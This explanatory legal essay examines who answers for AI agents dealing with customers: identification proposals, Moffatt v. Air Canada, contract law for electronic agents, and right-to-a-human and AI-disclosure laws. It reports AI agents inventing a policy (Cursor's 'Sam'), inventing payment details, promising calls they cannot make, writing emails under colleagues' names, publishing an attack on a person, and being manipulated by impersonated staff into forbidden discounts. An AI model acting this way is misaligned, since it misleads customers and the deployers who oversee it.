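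*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that credentials expire and that deployers renew them when the underlying model changes. Under this recommendation, Andon Labs would have had to renew Mona's credentials within about two months of opening the café, when it switched the agent from Google's model to OpenAI's.

Some of this may become law in the United States. Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*). The bill would have the federal standards institute, NIST, choose or develop open protocols for verifying an agent's identity, registration and actions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

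### What agents on the market disclose

Few agents offered outsiders much of this at the end of 2025. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. For 21 of the agents, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven had stable, published technical details that a website could use to recognise them, while six imitated an ordinary person's Chrome browser. Companies that sell tools for building business agents generally left disclosure to the business that deployed the agent.

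Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests to websites. The signature proves a request came from OpenAI's product, but not which customer was using it. Web Bot Auth, a protocol that Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* recommends, also identifies only the provider behind a bot. With such a signature, someone in Shambaugh's position would at least have known which company to ask.

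The AI Agent Index measures what developers document. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose more in practice. The Index's *Further Details* page dates the snapshot to 31 December 2025, and the Index does not cover OpenClaw.

The Index has even less on how to reach a human. It names each agent's developer and legal entity, and its description of method mentions "contact mechanisms", but none of its 45 fields records how an outsider could complain about something an agent had done. When the researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, only 23% responded, with substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents. A company might take a complaint more seriously than a request to correct an entry, but it would also have more reason to avoid answering.

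### Should identification be compulsory?

Compulsory identification could reduce people's privacy considerably. Chan and colleagues warned that companies could use IDs to follow a person's agent from site to site, much as they use cookies, and that governments could force the release of users' names. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that less anonymity could deter whistleblowers. *Private Again* (2026) argues that anonymous agents can help shoppers, because a seller that doesn't know whom an agent represents lacks the information it would need to discriminate against that person.

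Hadfield and colleagues propose keeping names private until a legal process calls for them. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues that accountability need not depend on revealing identity, and that China has built a national system on this basis. How reassuring this is depends on whether people trust the government not to misuse the system. But Shambaugh's own conduct supports keeping records private. He found clues to the deployer's location and withheld them because he did not want a witch hunt. A private register could have given a court the name without giving it to angry strangers. The privacy objection is weak for shops anyway, since businesses that sell to the public often have to name themselves already.

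Identification would also burden hobbyists who run their own agents. They could lose access to services or have to go through a large company to get an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service modeled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. They recommend only limited experiments for now, and would still let agents without IDs use services. Hadfield and colleagues would ask for more information when an agent does something riskier, such as opening a bank account. This is sensible, but it might well have missed MJ Rathbun, which used its blog to attack someone, because offering free code and writing a blog look harmless.

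The hardest objection to answer is that the worst deployers will not comply. A scammer can run an open model at home and either leave it unregistered or borrow someone else's ID. The usual reply is to put the duty on the services scammers need, such as banks and telephone companies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) compares tracing agents to the checks banks must make on their customers. But a service that asks only agents for identification has to recognise them first, and an agent that imitates a human's browser may get through.

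MJ Rathbun's deployer seems to have been careless rather than a scammer. By their own account, they took some care to protect their own data but very little over what the agent did to anyone else. If GitHub had verified who owned the account, the deployer might have registered willingly, and might then have read the blog post before the agent published it. Compulsory identification would probably do more to change the behaviour of careless deployers than to catch criminals.

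## Air Canada and Cursor: when a business is bound by what its agent says

A chatbot on Air Canada's website gave Jake Moffatt wrong advice about a refund. Moffatt always knew which company to complain to, and the airline admitted that the advice was misleading. But it refused to pay, arguing that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told a customer.

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot said customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page where Air Canada ruled out claims made after travel. According to the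 Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund the day before flying home.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. The argument would have been weak even if a human clerk had given the information, since companies generally answer for what their staff tell customers at work.

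Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it had carelessly told them something wrong or misleading, that they had reasonably relied on it, and that this had cost them money. Reasonable reliance was the hardest to show, because the correct rule was one click away, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The airline also cited its contract terms but never produced them.

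Moffatt received $812.02 in Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (Two sums in the decision are each $10 out, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been $670.88.)

### What the ruling is worth

A small-claims decision does not bind other courts. In a message to a lawyers' mailing list, Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* doubted that the rules on AI and corporate liability would come from a small-claims court. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, found little evidence of why the airline had been negligent. The criticism is fair, but Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal could not assess its testing or maintenance. A better-prepared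 airline might have shown that it had taken care, or produced the contract terms. It would probably still have lost the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. As Sookman points out, an American court had already held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal issued by its computer.

A Chinese court reached what looks like the opposite result in January 2026. A user had asked an AI app about a university, and the app invented a campus. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay*. Sixth Tone reported that the court held that an AI cannot make legally binding expressions of intent, and that the developer had not authorised this one to speak for the company.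 The lawyer Ivy Liang writes that neither side appealed, that Chinese courts hold such providers liable only if they were at fault, and that clear warnings to users help providers avoid liability.

The two results can be reconciled by looking at what each company deployed its chatbot to do. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to inform customers, whereas the Hangzhou app answered questions on any subject and was not deployed to settle compensation claims. A shop that lets an agent set prices has given it the authority that the Hangzhou developer withheld. The Hangzhou court's other reason, that an AI cannot express intent at all, would have much wider effects if other courts took it literally. A shop would not be bound by any price its agent quoted, but nor would customers be bound by any purchase they had agreed with the agent.

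### Cursor's invented rule

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, found that it logged them out whenever they switched between computers. One emailed customer support and quickly got a reply, signed "Sam", saying that each subscription covered only one device as "a core security feature". According to CCStartup's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), the user did not suspect that Sam was software. Sam had made up the rule to explain the logouts.

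The user posted the answer on Reddit, where other programmers took it as official. Many of them work on several machines every day, and some said they were cancelling. One wrote that their workplace was dropping the product. Fortune described a wave of cancellations. AI Global Tech (2025) reported that three hours after the post, a Cursor employee replied, "Hey! We have no such policy," and blamed an AI support bot. Moderators later locked the discussion and removed the post.

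Cursor could hardly have enforced Sam's rule. A company normally has to change the contract to restrict what its subscribers have already paid for, and a support email about a nonexistent rule does not change it. But customers who believed the email had no reason to look up their rights, and Cursor lost money when they left.

Moffatt had far less trouble reaching a human than the Cursor user did. Moffatt telephoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed claiming the fare after travel, and the employee, who could have corrected Moffatt's mistake, did not. Moffatt later exchanged emails with staff for weeks. One employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which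 Moffatt did not accept. The staff Moffatt reached would not pay the claim, and Rivers ordered the airline to pay 15 months after the flights.

The Cursor user wrote to the support address and heard back only from Sam, then reached a human within hours by complaining in public. This worked partly because Sam's answer seemed to affect every customer and correcting it cost Cursor nothing. A public complaint about one passenger's $650 might have drawn much less attention. Complaining in public is also a poor substitute for a contact address, since it depends on the company reading the right forum and the moderators leaving the post up.

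### How software makes a contract

Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada had been careless, whereas a customer with a contract only has to show that the business agreed to a price and did not keep to it. But a contract requires two parties who intend to make it, and when Luna sells a mug at Andon Market, no human at Andon Labs knows about the sale.

American law addressed this long before agents like Luna existed. Every state except New York has adopted the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, an "electronic agent", meaning a program that acts or responds without human review, can form a contract with a person. Two such programs can also contract with each other, "even if no individual was aware of" what they agreed. According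 to the drafters' official comment, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. Andon Labs intends to sell mugs when it puts Luna on the shop telephone, and that intention is enough for each sale.

The drafters regarded such a program as a tool, and held that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. Their examples were simple, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts within preset limits. They foresaw that AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

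In 2024 the United Nations' trade law commission adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no force until a country enacts it. It expressly covers systems that can give different outputs for the same input, such as language models. Under article 7, the parties may agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits. For a shop, all of these point to the deployer, not the model's developer. Someone buying a mug will not negotiate terms, but businesses that trade with each other regularly could agree on more detailed rules, and *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*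 (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides standard terms for them to use.

Lawyers also ask whether an employee or other representative had authority to make a deal. Actual authority is what the business has told the representative they may do. Apparent authority is what the business's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe the representative may do. For example, a shop might privately tell its clerk never to give discounts, but leave the clerk alone at the till to quote prices. If the clerk gives a discount to a customer who doesn't know about the instruction, the shop will usually have to honour it.

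Traditionally only a legal person can be an agent in this sense, so these rules do not strictly apply to Luna. A court could still borrow the reasoning, and would reach much the same result as if it treated Luna as a tool. Under that reasoning, Luna gains no authority by announcing that it owns the shop, because a representative cannot create their own authority. But Andon Labs gives Luna authority by putting it on the only telephone where customers can ask the price of a mug. A deployer could narrow this authority with a notice beside the telephone stating that a named employee must approve any discount above 10%. The notice would also tell customers which human to ask for.

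Some scholars think it goes too far to attribute terms to a business when its AI set them by its own judgement. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. The instruction to run a shop at a profit is vague. But contract law usually judges intention by what the other side could see, and customers see the goods on the shelves and the prices the agent quotes, not its instructions. Allowing vague instructions as a defence would also give deployers a reason to guide their agents as little as possible.

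### When the other side knows it is a mistake

A business can sometimes escape a price that its agent quoted by mistake, but American law is more generous to customers who make mistakes. Under section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a person who types 1,000 instead of 100 can cancel the order if the program gave them no chance to correct the error, provided that they report it promptly, return the goods and have not benefited from them. The Act gives businesses no matching right when their own program makes the error, so they have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

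Under that law, a party who makes a mistake alone is normally bound by the deal, unless the other party knew of the mistake, or in some places should have known, and tried to take advantage of it. The rule is easy enough to apply when two people bargain, but in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) the Singapore Court of Appeal had to apply it to deals made by two computers.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges, and orders on its own exchange dwindled. Its software then calculated that two customers trading with borrowed money might not be able to repay their loans, and bought Ether for them at the best price available. That price came from a company called B2C2, whose trading software was asking 10 Bitcoin for each Ether, about 250 times the market rate. Maxime Boonen, a director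 of B2C2, had programmed this price as a fallback for when the exchange had too few orders to base a price on. B2C2 received about 3,093 Bitcoin for Ether worth about 12 Bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won.

Most of the judges thought there had been no mistake about the terms, because both programs had worked as designed. The customers had been wrong only in assuming that the exchange would not fail. The judges also considered that, even if there had been a relevant mistake, B2C2 would have had to know about it, and no human there had known about the trades until they were over. They therefore looked at what Boonen knew when he wrote the program, and at anything he or whoever ran it learned before the trades. They asked whether he realised, or should have realised, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and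 whether he meant to profit from that. The trial judge had found that he meant mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and the majority accepted this.

Lord Mance dissented. He would have let the court undo a deal that both sides recognised as a mistake once they saw it, as long as it was easy to reverse and no one else had come to depend on it. Any human trader who saw the trades would have known something had gone badly wrong, and Boonen emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

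The majority's test suited B2C2's software because the software was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. Boonen had chosen the figure 10, so a court could ask him why. Nobody chooses an agent's prices this way. The developer trained the model without knowing the shop would exist, and the deployer wrote a prompt about making a profit. The agent's notes and months of messages from customers and suppliers then shaped the price, and on another day the same request might have produced a different one. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

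Suppose a wholesaler emails Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, a price list with a misplaced decimal point, and Mona orders 6,000 napkins at a hundredth of their price. Mona's log might show that it recognised the mistake and ordered quickly, before anyone could correct it. A human buyer who did this probably couldn't hold the wholesaler to the price. Under the programmer test, a court would ask what Andon Labs' staff knew when they set Mona up, and they knew nothing about the pricing mistake. The test also counts what the people running the system learn before the deal, so it would count the knowledge of a supervisor who saw the log and let the order go ahead. But that gives deployers a reason not to read the logs. It would be fairer to treat what the log shows as the deployer's own knowledge, or to ask, as Lord Mance did, what a human would have recognised on seeing the deal. UNCITRAL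 considered a rule on whose state of mind counts, but left the question to judges.

### A Cybertruck for a dollar

The customer's state of mind is easier to judge when the customer is human. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes an office deployment in which a vending agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a Happy Hour, with everything, including special orders, priced at $1. A customer, whom the company calls Adam, asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was on the menu. The agent replied "absolutely YES!" and added the truck to an order that already had three tungsten cubes, for a total of $14. Adam was presumably joking or testing the agent, but suppose he had paid and then demanded the truck.

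Andon Labs could not defend itself by saying that no human had approved the sale, because section 14 does not require human approval. The price alone would not be a defense either, since courts do not normally ask whether a bargain was fair. Under article 7 of the Model Law, the agent's answer would count as Andon Labs' answer, however unexpected it was.

Lack of authority is a better defence. An agent that stocks an office vending machine and takes special orders can reasonably appear to have the power to sell snacks, and also tungsten cubes once it has sold a few. But nothing Andon Labs had done suggested that the agent could sell cars.

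Mistake is also a good defence, though not a straightforward one. The agent meant to charge $1, so the mistake was Andon Labs' assumption that its agent would not sell goods at a ruinous loss. The customers in *Quoine* made a similar assumption, and it did not help them. But no human in that case saw the price before the trade, whereas Adam did and must have known that nobody sells trucks for a dollar. Courts read an offer as a reasonable person would, so Adam would get his dollar back but not the truck. In 1999 a federal court in New York used this principle to reject a man's claim to a fighter jet that Pepsi had jokingly offered for seven million points in a television advertisement.

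Countries that adopt the Model Law can include an optional article 8 for such cases. Under it, the customer cannot rely on the agent's action if the deployer could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the deployer did not expect it. Adam would fail this test too. But the first condition gets harder for deployers to meet as they learn more about their agents. Andon Labs' report lists giving discounts against explicit instructions as a common mistake, so the company would struggle to argue that it could not reasonably have expected the next unauthorised discount.

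In the actual case, after someone questioned the Happy Hour's finances, the agent warned Andon Labs that the goods it had sold for $40 would cost about $493,345 to supply, and it cancelled the Happy Hour orders. Cancelling the truck order was right. But anyone who had ordered a bag of sweets for $1 had a much better claim than Adam, because shops often sell cheap things at a loss to attract customers. The claim to three cubes for $3 is stronger than Adam's but weaker than the claim to the sweets. A newcomer might have taken the price for a promotion, but a colleague who had followed Claudius's losses on tungsten would have known it wasn't one.

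Other customers were harder to excuse. One corrected the agent's arithmetic until it agreed to sell him $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and then paid the $1,000 out of the credit. He didn't lie, but he knew what he was doing and gave nothing in return. Others copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. Such deception would normally let the deployer cancel the sale even if the price were believable. Nobody received a laptop, because a human still had to complete each purchase.

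The analysis of a 25% discount is different at almost every step. Suppose Andon Labs has told Luna never to give discounts, but Luna sells a polite customer the $28 mug for $21. Luna quotes every price in the shop, so it appears to have authority over this one, and the customer cannot know about the instruction. Nothing about the price suggests a mistake either, since shops often take 25% off and, at the margins Luna has described, $21 would probably still cover what the shop paid for the mug. The sale binds Andon Labs, which can only stop Luna from giving the next customer a discount.

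Luna can generally withdraw the discount, though, at any point before the customer accepts it. If Luna promises $7 back after the customer has already paid $28, an American court might not enforce the promise, because the customer gave nothing in return for it. But a customer who paid $28 because Luna had told them they could claim the discount afterwards is in Moffatt's position and could sue for misrepresentation.

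Moffatt also had a screenshot. Someone who agrees a price with Luna over the shop telephone has no such record, and Andon Labs would hold any recording or transcript. The company would have good reason to produce it. When Air Canada brought no evidence of what its bereavement fare would have been, Rivers assumed the evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure.

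## Laws on reaching a human and on being told that you face an AI

Contract law can make Andon Labs honour a price that Luna quoted, but it does not entitle the customer to discuss the price with a person. A legislature could go further and require customers to speak to a human before dealing with an AI agent, though no law in the EU, the UK or the United States seems to require this of shops. The nearest equivalent is probably a 2025 Illinois statute that bans AI from conducting therapy and allows it to perform only supporting tasks under a licensed therapist.

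Legislators have mostly responded to the opposite complaint, from people who can easily reach a machine but not a human. The resulting rules give customers a way to get from the machine to a person. Most of these rules apply only to particular industries or to large companies, so they would not cover a gift shop.

### Financial services and platforms

A consumer in the EU who is buying insurance, a loan or an investment online can insist on dealing with a human if the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. Directive 2023/2673 gives them this right so that they can better understand how the contract would affect their finances, according to a European Parliament summary. Lexgo's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* explains that the right applies before the sale, and after it only "if justifiable". It is therefore mainly a right to an explanation before signing, and someone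 with a complaint about a policy they already hold may have to argue that their case qualifies.

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 19 December 2025 and apply it from 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). Arthur Cox's *Distance marketing reforms* (2026) notes that the new rules form a chapter of the EU's general Consumer Rights Directive, but the chapter covers only financial services. Ireland added the rules to its Consumer Rights Act, and Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) describes the result as a right to speak to a person instead of an AI chatbot. If a shop let customers pay for an expensive print through an online lender, the lender would probably have to provide a person to explain the loan, but the shop would not have to provide one to explain the price.

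Online platforms have a broader duty under the EU's Digital Services Act, which since February 2024 has required them to give users a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools. A shop that sells its own goods on its own website is not a platform. If it sold through a marketplace, customers could reach a human at the marketplace, but that person might know nothing about the shop.

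### Spain's three-minute rule

Spain's new customer service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), bans companies from using answering machines and similar tools as the only form of customer service. A chatbot must let customers ask for a human at any point in the conversation. When customers ask, the company must, on average, connect 95% of them within three minutes to someone who answers in real time and identifies themselves.

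A customer who is still dissatisfied can ask for a supervisor or a quality department. If the company cannot transfer them within three minutes, it may call them back, but it must do so on the same working day. Access to someone with more authority may matter more than reaching a first person within three minutes. The clerks at Andon Market, for example, are easy to reach but can't change a price.

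Under the law, a customer who complains also receives a reference number, and the company must give a reasoned answer within 15 working days, or five days if the dispute is about a bill or a wrongful charge. The company must be able to prove that it complied. If an agent lost its note of a complaint and never answered, the company would be in breach even if no human there had heard of the complaint.

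The law came into force on 28 December 2025, but companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, as El Derecho's *Ley 10/2025 de atención a la clientela* noted in November. The law's preamble gives them six months, presumably a leftover from an earlier draft. Consumer authorities can then penalise breaches under Spain's general consumer law.

The law covers companies of any size that supply water, energy, passenger transport, post, telecommunications or financial services, although the rules of their own sector take priority. It covers other sellers only if, in the previous year, they or their corporate group had at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million. It therefore doesn't cover an independent gift shop, which is far below all three thresholds.

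Smaller firms are still covered by the general consumer law, which has an older and vaguer version of the same right. The provision, quoted in the Ministerio de Consumo's *Informe sobre la aplicación del artículo 21 del Real Decreto Legislativo 1/2007*, says that customer service by telephone or electronic means must guarantee "atención personal directa" (direct personal attention). Companies may use other technical means only in addition to this. The article has no size threshold. The Comunidad de Madrid's advice to consumers, *Servicios de atención al cliente*, repeats the rule, and the commentary *Modificaciones operadas en el TRLGDCU por el Real Decreto-ley 37/2020* lists failure to provide such attention as a consumer offence.

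Because the article contrasts personal attention with technical means, a shop would have only a weak argument that a patient AI agent gives every caller direct personal attention. But the article sets no time limit and does not mention a supervisor. The ministry also reads the article as letting companies choose how they provide customer service, so the duty applies only if they use the telephone or electronic means.

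### Bills and laws in the United States

Americans have no general right to reach a human, but Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice proposed one in July 2025. Their *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* would require a business that uses AI for customer service to disclose this at the start of each conversation, tell customers that they can ask for a human in the United States, and transfer them immediately if they do. Businesses would report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) every year on whether they had complied, and the FTC would treat breaches as unfair or deceptive practices.

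The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and seems to have gone no further. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The bill's duties on AI would cover any business that aims to make a profit, including a sole trader, and nearly any electronic communication with a consumer "in furtherance of commerce". The bill's threshold of 50 employees applies only to the part that penalises companies for moving call centres abroad. Luna's telephone checkout would probably be covered, so a customer could ask for a human and Luna would have to find one at once. The human would not need any authority, so the shop could perhaps comply by handing the phone to a clerk.

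Some of the bill has more to do with jobs than with customers. About three million Americans work in call centres, and official projections show 150,000 fewer such jobs by 2033, according to TCPAWorld's *TALK TO A HUMAN OR PAY THE PRICE* (2025). That is why the human taking the call would have to be in the United States. An Andon Labs employee in Stockholm could not take it, even if they knew the shop well and could authorise a refund.

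California already has a narrow law of this kind. Since January 2026, it has required food delivery platforms to provide a human when their automated system cannot resolve a customer's problem. It does not cover a shop that sells pistachios over the counter.

### Could an agent alone be "direct and effective" contact?

The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires online traders to give an email address and other details that let customers contact them rapidly and communicate with them "in a direct and effective manner". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted those words in 2008, in case C-298/07. A German consumer federation had sued an insurer that sold car policies only online and did not give customers a telephone number until they had bought a policy.

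The court held that an email address was not enough and that the insurer had to offer a second means of contact, though not necessarily a telephone. A web form could be enough if staff answered promptly by email. However, a customer who had contacted the insurer electronically and then lost internet access, for example while travelling, could ask for a channel that did not need it. Under the ruling, contact is "direct" if no third party stands between the customer and the trader, even if it is not a spoken conversation. It is "effective" if customers get adequate information within a time that fits their needs or reasonable expectations.

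The same federation later sued Amazon, which made customers click through several steps to reach a chat or request a call back. In case C-649/17, decided in 2019, the court held that the Consumer Rights Directive did not oblige every online trader to set up a telephone line. It weighed consumer protection against the freedom to run a business, and held that a chat or call back could be enough if it allowed direct and efficient communication. The part of the ruling about telephone lines is now out of date, because the EU changed the directive to require distance sellers to give both a telephone number and an email address from May 2022. Contact must still be quick and efficient.

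Neither case involved AI, but an agent fits the court's definitions fairly well. It answers immediately, even at night, and if it is the trader's own tool, as the tribunal in Moffatt's case treated Air Canada's chatbot, the customer doesn't have to go through a third party. Whether the contact is effective depends on what the agent can do. One that can look up an order and pay a refund will often be more useful than a human who can only take a message. Wren, which promised customers calls it could not make, would not count as effective contact.

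An agent is least likely to be enough as a point of contact when the complaint is about the agent. Customers could not have relied on Claudius, for example, to correct the payment details it had invented. A court could follow the approach taken with the traveller in 2008, accepting the electronic channel in general but requiring another for customers whom that channel cannot help.

A court would probably not find a general right to reach a human in these old duties. The EU has expressly written such a right for financial services and platforms, which it would hardly have needed to do if every online trader already had to let customers reach a human. LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (June 2025) reported that the European Commission's review of consumer law had found no right across all sectors to insist on a human.

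The planned Digital Fairness Act may fill this gap. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* discusses human intervention as a possible topic, and the Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text and give businesses time to adapt. Even if the proposal includes a right to reach a human, shops probably won't have to comply before 2028.

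### The duty to disclose an AI

A customer who thinks they are talking to a human has no reason to ask for one. The Cursor user who received an invented rule from "Sam" was in this position. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction starts.

This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that came into force a few days earlier, postponed the Act's deadlines for high-risk systems but not this one, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It did delay a separate duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), so that extension has ended.

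The duty to inform people falls on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Andon Labs built the software around Mona using other companies' models, so it is probably both the provider and the deployer at the Stockholm café. A shopkeeper who rented a finished agent would usually be only the deployer, and the company that supplied the agent would have to inform people.

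The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued in July, explain how this applies to agents. An agent should disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. If the provider cannot predict whether the agent will deal with humans, the provider should design it to disclose this wherever such contact is reasonably likely, including with someone who represents a company. Suppliers' staff and licensing officials would therefore be entitled to know that Mona is an AI and that it acts for Andon Labs. Mona wrote its emails in colleagues' names before August, but the same emails would plainly breach the guidelines today.

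The guidelines are not binding, and they go beyond the Act on one point. Article 50 requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but it does not mention the person behind it. A company could therefore argue in court that it need not name that person. For an overcharged customer, the company's name is more useful than knowing that Luna is software.

A company also cannot avoid disclosure just because its staff could have checked a message. It is exempt only if a human properly reviews the text and sends it as the main person in the correspondence. If Andon Labs adopted Willison's proposal that humans approve outbound actions, and an employee clicked "approve" on Mona's emails while Mona carried on the conversation, the emails would probably still have to identify Mona as an AI.

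Disclosure is unnecessary where a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI, but William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* notes that the Commission wants this exception read narrowly. Another exception covers systems that serve only scientific research. In the Commission's example, researchers testing whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one need not tell participants beforehand which voice is AI. Andon Labs describes its café as an experiment, but the café also sells coffee, and a system with a second purpose has to comply.

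The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, but the Act caps fines for small companies at the lower figure. A provider with a turnover of €300,000 could be fined at most €9,000.

American disclosure laws vary by state. Since July 2019, it has been illegal in California to use a bot online to deliberately mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. A business that clearly discloses the bot does not break this law. The law requires intent and covers websites and apps, so it probably does not apply to Luna's telephone in the shop. Maine's law, in force since September 2025, requires a business to tell consumers about an AI if they might reasonably take it for a human, even if the business does not intend to mislead them. In Utah, an ordinary shop has to disclose its AI only when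 a customer clearly asks.

### The UK's guidance on agents

The UK has no special statute for agents that deal with customers, but its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has explained how it would apply existing law. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published in March, tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. It also says they should disclose the agent if knowing about it might affect a customer's decisions. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding. The law behind it is, however, and the CMA can fine businesses up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

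The CMA also tells businesses to keep a human in the loop, meaning someone who actively checks the agent's decisions. With refunds, for example, an experienced person should regularly read the agent's exchanges with customers and check that it has applied the right time limits and amounts. This would be a good way to find a case like the unpaid refund in Andon Labs' simulation. But the reviewer might never speak to a customer, and the guidance does not give customers a right to ask for a human. Businesses must not make it hard for people to exercise their rights, so an agent that kept refusing valid refunds could put its deployer in breach. The deployer could correct this by improving the agent or by giving customers a human to write to.

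### Two gift shops

Suppose two small shops, one in San Francisco and one in Madrid, each have a clerk who fills the shelves and an AI agent that sets prices and answers customers. Neither shop sells financial services or delivers food.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Does it cover the small shop? |
|---|---|---|
| EU right to a human in financial services | Applies since June 2026 | Madrid: no, wrong sector |
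| Spain's Law 10/2025 | In force, with time to adapt until 28 December | Madrid: no, too small |
| Spain's general consumer law | In force | Madrid: yes, for customer service by telephone or electronic means |
| EU contact duties for distance sales | In force | Madrid: yes, if it sells online |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | Applies since August 2026 | Madrid: yes, but the duty is the provider's |
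| California's food delivery law | In force since January 2026 | San Francisco: no, wrong sector |
| California's bot law | In force since July 2019 | San Francisco: yes online, probably not on the shop telephone |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Bill only | San Francisco: it would be covered |

Three of the four rules in force that expressly provide for human contact exempt the small shop. The exception is Spain's general consumer law.

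In San Francisco, a customer who has paid too much for a mug can therefore complain to the agent, but the shop does not have to provide a human. General laws against deceptive practices prohibit the shop from deceiving the customer, but it can truthfully say that no human is available.

In Madrid, the same customer can ask to deal with a person if the shop takes complaints by telephone or online. The owner could probably satisfy the law by having the clerk answer, even if the clerk then had to ask the agent what to do. The customer can also fill in an official complaint form, which shops in the Madrid region must keep, and send it to the consumer authorities. They will look for the business's owner and don't need the agent's cooperation.

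Exempting small businesses makes less sense when AI agents run them. The owner of an ordinary small shop is often behind the counter, but an AI-run shop may be small because it has hardly any staff. Its customers may find it harder to reach a human than a large airline's customers, who usually can eventually. Headcount is an especially poor test for such businesses, since a company with ten employees could serve a great many customers through agents. Spain's law would still cover that company once its turnover passed €50 million, but a chain of AI-run shops could grow quite large before then.

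### What a human costs and what customers want

Mitchell (2025) reported in *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* that industry analysts warned the American bill could create more problems than it solved. Smart Customer Service's *Bill Seeks to Protect Americans’ Access to U.S.-Based Customer Service* includes two critics of the bill. Baker Johnson of the contact-centre software company UJET argued that customers suffer from outdated and disconnected systems, and that it matters less whether they reach an AI. The other critic feared that the bill would discourage innovation and harm both service and jobs. Johnson's company sells the kind of system he recommends, but he has a point, because a human who cannot see the order or change the price is not much help.

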